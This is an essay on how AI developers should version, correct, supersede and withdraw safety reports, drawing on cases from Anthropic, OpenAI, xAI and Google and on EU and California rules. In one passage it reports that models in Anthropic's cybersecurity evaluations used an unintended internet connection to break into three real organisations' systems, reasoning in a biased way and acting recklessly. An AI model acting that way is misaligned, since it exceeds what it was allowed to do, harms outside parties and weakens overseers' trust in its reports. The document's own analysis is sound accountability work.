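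The old report is still worth keeping. In August Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological weapons filters had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. The February report came out during that period, so readers need its original text to compare what Anthropic told the public about its filters with what was happening.

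Scores can go out of date even when nobody has found a mistake. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, as in the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may differ from the ones it published when those models launched. A model can therefore have one score in its own card and another in its successor's.

If the company never revises the original, current information also ends up spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has an October 2026 update covering both GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and a separate addendum dated 29 October. A customer who uses Luna has to read both alongside the original card and work out which statements still hold.

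### Combining the two designs

A company can avoid most of these problems by publishing frozen editions and a living page that points to the newest one. It would take five steps:

1. **Give each edition a number and a permanent address.** Even a corrected typo gets a new number, so that two different texts never share a name.
2. **Keep a "latest" page at a fixed address.** It always leads to the newest edition, which is a complete report with all earlier addenda worked into it.
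3. **Publish a date and a hash for each file.** A reader can then check that a saved copy is the edition somebody cited.
4. **Keep an append-only log.** The company adds an entry for each edition and never edits or deletes an old one. If an entry is wrong, a later entry corrects it.
5. **Put a banner on every old edition.** It tells readers that a newer edition exists and links to it.

A company that secretly swapped a report file could also swap the hash printed beside it, so it should send the hash to its customers and regulators too. It should compute the hash from the report file rather than the web page, because edits elsewhere on the page can change the page's hash. ConductAtlas saved OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card on 20 and 27 August 2026 and got two different hashes, although the only change it described was to the page's introductory information and list of blog posts.

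The company can keep its promise never to alter an old edition by putting the banner on the web page around the file, not in the file itself. Downloaded copies won't have the banner, so the company should also print the address of the "latest" page on the front of every edition.

Zhu's collection of frameworks works much this way. Each file has a hash, and when a company replaces a document, the new version gets its own row and the old one stays. Zhu never alters the companies' documents, and records corrections to the collection in a separate file with the date and reason. A single author does this for some 50 documents from twelve companies, so a developer should be able to do it for its own documents without great difficulty.

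Safety is a better reason to hesitate about keeping old editions unchanged. An old edition might describe a way past a filter that helps attackers more than the company expected, and a strict rule against alteration would keep that description online. The company should be able to remove the passage, provided it publishes the shortened text as a new edition, logs the date and reason, and gives the regulator the full original. Companies may also dislike old editions because they make it easy to see where safeguards have weakened. But critics can save copies anyway, so removing old editions mostly inconveniences ordinary customers.

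### One figure in three designs

Larch's filter missed 1% of dangerous requests in May and 2% after 14 July. Suppose the company publishes an update for each of its three changes, on 9 June, 14 July and 1 September. The table shows what readers would find if the company kept only a living document, only a frozen report with addenda, or both in the combined design.

| Day and question | Living document only | Frozen report with addenda | Combined design |
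|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July: how much does the filter miss now? | 2% | 1% in the report, and 2% in an addendum she has to find | 2%, in edition 3, through the "latest" page |
| 20 July: what did the company claim at release? | No answer, unless somebody saved the May text | 1% | 1%, in edition 1, under a banner linking to edition 3 |
| 1 April, after Larch's retirement: what did the filter miss on 10 June? | 2%, which is wrong for that date | 1%, once she has checked that no addendum changed it before 14 July | 1%, in edition 2, which the log dates to 9 June |

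Readers could easily make the mistake in the last row, because nothing in the September text would show that the figure had once been lower. A good changelog in a living document would help, but readers would still have to trust the company's account of the text it had replaced.

### How long to keep old editions

Existing retention rules mostly concern private records. Under Measure 10.1 of the EU Code, the European Commission expects companies to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can ask for them. For Larch, the ten years run from 5 May 2026 to May 2036, about nine years after the model's retirement. The minimum for records of serious incidents is five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later.

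The ten-year rule has two gaps. First, companies must keep the information "up-to-date", but the Code does not explicitly require them to keep each version they replace. Second, the ten years start when the model goes on the market, and the Commission treats later versions from the same training run as the same model. A company that released a new version of Larch in 2030 might therefore have to keep that version's documentation for only six years.

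In its proposed transparency law, Anthropic suggested that companies keep copies of their safety frameworks, and of updates to them, for at least five years, but it suggested no period for system cards. California's five-year rule covers the information that companies redact.

None of these rules requires a company to keep old reports public. Legislators could close both gaps by requiring every public edition to stay online for ten years from its own publication date. Storing a few hundred pages costs almost nothing. The Code already accepts the reasoning behind such a rule for incidents, noting that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns that one has happened.

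### Independent archives

Until companies keep their own editions, outsiders have to. Zhu recovered fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, including both of Meta's files labelled 1.1. Scholars had earlier used the same library to study over a million privacy policies. The library can't save everything, though, and Zhu could not retrieve the three withdrawn versions of Anthropic's compliance framework.

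Other archives track a fixed list of pages. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from twelve generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. It collects the services' policies, so its list may not include system cards. It could also miss a version that was online for only a few hours between two checks.

Automatic comparison produces false alarms too. On 4 September 2026 ConductAtlas recorded a change to the GPT-5.5 card that had never happened, because its software had read menus, link labels and other parts of the surrounding web page as part of the card. It withdrew the record on 8 October, but until then anyone who trusted it would have believed that OpenAI had edited its card. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) keeps the false entry online under a notice that gives the date, the reason and a correction number. The notice is a good model for a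 developer's own banners.

The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on a dashboard called Watchtower. But comparing saved pages can't show that a report should have changed and didn't. For that, a person has to compare events. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to the Midas Project that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

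The European AI Office could build a more complete record than any of these groups because it should receive every updated Model Report, including those the public never sees. If it published each report's edition number, date and hash, which reveal none of the contents, a company could no longer replace a report without leaving a trace.

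## Corrected, superseded and withdrawn findings

Permanent editions preserve mistakes, so a company also has to mark the findings that readers should stop relying on. In November 2025, xAI disclosed such a mistake in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card*. Its test of whether a model refuses harmful requests contains several thousand prompts in six languages, but while testing Grok 4.1, the company realised that it had used only the English prompts for the results in earlier model cards. The new card warns readers not to compare its scores directly with the old ones.

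The new card appeared 89 days after the card for Grok 4. xAI included Grok 4's scores on honesty, biology and several other tests for comparison, but no corrected refusal score. Readers learned that the old figure was wrong, but not by how much. The difference could be large. If a sixth of the prompts were in English, and a model answered 1% of those and 8% of the rest, its true rate of almost 7% would have appeared as 1%. A business still using Grok 4 had little reason to read the card for Grok 4.1, so a notice belongs on the older card too.

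Rules for correcting, superseding and withdrawing findings are the least developed part of the subject. The EU Code requires a company to update a Model Report that turns out to be materially inaccurate and log the change, but it doesn't specify a label for the old finding. No law or published proposal seems to set out when a developer must withdraw a finding, or which other reports the developer must then check. Developers could borrow labels from academic journals, which issue corrections for mistakes that leave a paper's conclusion standing, expressions of concern for unresolved doubts, and retractions for findings that nobody should rely on.

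For safety reports, the labels might work like this:

| What has happened | Label | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody mistyped a figure or a name | Corrected | Fix it in a new edition and log the old and new text |
| A better test has given a different result | Superseded | Keep the old result as a record of the old test, with a link to the new one |
| The test or the reasoning was faulty | Withdrawn | Stop using the finding, recheck every conclusion that relied on it and repeat the work |
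| Qualified outsiders reject the conclusion | Disputed | Link to the criticism beside the conclusion and publish a reply |

A label would apply to a single finding, so a report could lose one test result and keep the rest.

### Clerical errors

Anthropic lists corrections in a changelog at the front of its system cards, and many are trivial. In October 2025, it corrected the name of a paper's first author in a footnote to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card. In February 2026, it lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark scores from 70.7% to 70.6%. Some errors hardly need a label. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI directs readers to the wrong table for its honesty results, but the right one is easy to find on the page before.

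A small edit can change how people should read a result. Anthropic dated its Claude Opus 4.8 card 28 May 2026. Six days later it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in one section. Readers of the original wording might have expected a larger budget to raise the score, when the model's token use had in fact been unlimited. Anthropic logged both the old and new wording, which is the right way to handle any mistake in a test's settings.

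Another correction to the Opus 4.6 card changed the description of a commitment from covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to covering "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that it was restoring the wording of the Opus 4.5 card, where it had made the commitment. Because Anthropic named the source, readers who suspect that the change weakened the commitment can check the original wording.

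### Results that better work replaced

A superseded result was a fair measurement when it was made. Larch's March score of 40% is an example, because the researcher who got 65% in August used a method the company's testers didn't have.

Risk ratings can be superseded in the same way. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, it wrote that its arguments probably still supported the old rating, according to The Next Web. It chose the higher rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change didn't imply that the February rating had been wrong when it was issued.

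Anthropic's account of three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations also later needed revising. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that some tests Anthropic had described to its models as offline were connected to the internet. Models had used the connection to get into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests had noticed until Anthropic began reviewing about 141,000 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

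Anthropic's original count of three incidents is superseded because the review missed some transcripts. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also took back part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. After more thorough analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' own statements. The explanation is better classed as withdrawn than superseded, because its reasoning was already weak in July.

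Anthropic regularly ran these tests before releasing models, and it considers the behaviour in these incidents more severe than anything it had reported in a system card. It plans to publish such findings regularly outside the cards, but it doesn't mention amending any card in the summary of its assessment. Without a notice on the card for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models involved, a customer could read the whole card without learning of the incident.

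An accidental internet connection can also distort a score, since a model might look up an answer or spend hours on the wrong target. Anthropic sensibly audited two benchmarks from the Claude Mythos 5 card for signs of harm, but a test that harmed nobody can still produce a wrong score.

### Faulty tests and omissions

Benchmark scores are often contaminated, meaning that the model has trained on the test questions and its score partly measures memory. On 24 November 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement about the model's training data. It had reported that the model trained on only the public training problems from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In fact, it had combined the public training and test problems, reshuffled them and trained the model on part of the mixture. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test problems with scores on a semi-private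 set that it had not used for training. In the changelog, Anthropic stated what it had got wrong, what was true and where the new scores came from, but not who had noticed the mistake.

Sometimes a company publishes a report without fixing a fault it knows about. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of part of the August risk report, and published the review. According to The Next Web, the criticisms included that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing these two in more detail. Publishing the criticisms was better than hiding them, but the company should also mark each affected result, because someone who looks up a single score needs to know whether it came from a leaked evaluation.

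A risk assessment can be wrong because it left something out. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor feedback platforms where its biological filters were off. In August it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February to "low". Anthropic now thinks the old rating was wrong when it was published, so that rating is withdrawn, unlike the February rating for misalignment.

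To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used another model to scan every message people had sent. The scan flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely. After withdrawing a finding, a developer should look for the same mistake elsewhere.

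### A disputed conclusion

In the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

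*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

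METR published its review on 5 November, 83 days after the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then.

Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. But an estimate 1.5% below a threshold, with a wide margin of error, can't show which side of the threshold the true value is on, and the public wording gave the impression that it could. This makes METR's criticism persuasive. Anthropic could answer much of it by publishing its estimate, the range around it and the caveat from the private version.

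It is unclear whether Anthropic has amended the August report. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, but it based that judgement on future models, so the announcement doesn't settle the dispute about the models it had in July. METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, but readers can't examine the evidence behind them, so they can't settle the dispute either.

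An amendment may also not end a dispute. Even after allowing for Anthropic's expected changes to the February risk report, METR objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In such a case, the company should keep the "disputed" label until it either satisfies the critics or drops the conclusion.

Anybody can object to a safety report, so a rule would have to specify whose objections are enough to label a conclusion "disputed". A reasonable minimum would be regulators and outside reviewers who have seen non-public evidence. The company must not control what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and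 the reviewers expect different terms in future. But a less scrupulous company could use a veto to keep its conclusions from being labelled "disputed".

### How a fault spreads

Companies often rely on old findings in new reports. Anthropic published its Claude Opus 4.1 card as an addendum to the Claude 4 card, which contains the details of its test methods. In the Opus 4.8 card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic says its assessment of alignment risk "remains unchanged" from its reports on Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote this in May, about two months before it discovered the incident involving Opus 4.7. Its assessment of Opus 4.8 therefore relied partly on an assessment of Opus 4.7 that lacked important evidence.

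Larch shows how an error can become more serious when later reports rely on it. Suppose the company measured the filter's 1% miss rate in May with English prompts only, and the filter misses 10% of dangerous requests in other languages. The company has since released two more models with the same filter. In the report on Larch Mini, it argued that Mini was about as safe as Larch. In the report on Larch Voice, a spoken version sold mainly abroad, it copied the miss rate from Mini's report and didn't mention Larch.

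| Model | Source of the 1% figure | Dangerous requests in other languages | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | The company's own test | 10% | 1.9% |
| Larch Mini | Larch's report | 30% | 3.7% |
| Larch Voice | Larch Mini's report | 70% | 7.3% |

If the company had decided to accept a miss rate of up to 5%, its conclusions about Larch and Mini would still hold after the correction, but its conclusion about Voice would not. The company could easily overlook the problem with Voice, because a search for reports that cite Larch would find only Mini's. Someone who looked only at Larch might treat the fault as minor.

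The EU Code would stop the company from using Mini as the formal reference model for Voice, because Mini never had a full assessment. But a company can reuse a single figure without making a formal comparison, and the rule may not apply outside the EU.

Each report should therefore list the earlier findings it relies on, with the report and edition each came from and the conclusion that depends on it. Voice's list would lead to Mini's report, and Mini's to Larch's. When the company withdrew the 1% figure, a simple program could follow the links and flag all three reports the same day. The company would then mark each affected conclusion as under review until somebody had rechecked it. The list should take little time to write, because the people who reuse a figure know where they got it.

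### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to correct a safety report, but it does ban certain false statements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of 11 September, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Legislators added that exemption to meet opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

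The ban applies to a statement at the time it is made. If Larch's company honestly reported in May that the model lacked the skill for a serious cyberattack, it did not break the law when a researcher proved otherwise in August. The rules on safety incidents do address later discoveries. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to.

The ban could still push a company to correct itself. If Larch's company repeated its claim in September, that would be a new statement, and the company could hardly call it reasonable. Leaving the May report online without a notice is a harder case. The Attorney General could argue that the company makes the claim again to everyone who opens the page. The company could reply that a dated report describes only what it believed in May. A "withdrawn" label would remove the doubt by making clear that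 the company no longer makes the claim.

Legislators could settle the question with a short amendment requiring large developers to mark any published finding about catastrophic risk within 30 days of learning that it is materially false.

### Lawsuits, candour and safe harbours

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about mistakes, because a correction gives anyone who sues them a written admission that the original was wrong and gives journalists a story. The Next Web put Anthropic's missing biological filters in its headline, and noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A rival that never looked for such a gap avoided that kind of coverage. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a developer with no published corrections is unusually careful or unusually secretive.

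Disclosing mistakes can also earn trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the same blogger, thezvi, wrote that the August report had moderately improved their opinion of Anthropic, assuming the company hadn't silently left out the worst. Thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. This is one specialist's view, and a nervous customer might react differently.

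A safe harbour could make disclosure less risky. If a company published a correction within a set time of discovering a fault, the state would not fine it for the original statement. This resembles the 30-day right to cure in Anthropic's proposed transparency law. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall) also proposes a safe harbour, but for outsiders who test models in good faith.

The safe harbour should not cover statements the company knew were false. Its period should start on the day the company has good reason to suspect a fault; otherwise the company could delay the deadline by never confirming one. Each correction would therefore have to give the date of discovery, which xAI left out of the Grok 4.1 card. If Anthropic understood the problem with its biological filters when the gap ended in April 2026, a 30-day safe harbour would have expired by the end of May, about eleven weeks before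 the August report.

A short deadline can produce a poor correction. Anthropic published its first account of the misconfigured tests six days after identifying the incidents, and later said its early analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose them quickly. A company could instead publish a brief notice within 30 days, stating which finding it no longer relies on, and have another 60 days to explain what went wrong.

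A California safe harbour would not stop a shareholder from suing under federal law. It would also add only modest protection under SB 53, because the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith already covers most honest mistakes. It would help most in borderline cases, such as a test the company should have checked more carefully, where lawyers might otherwise advise the company to say nothing.
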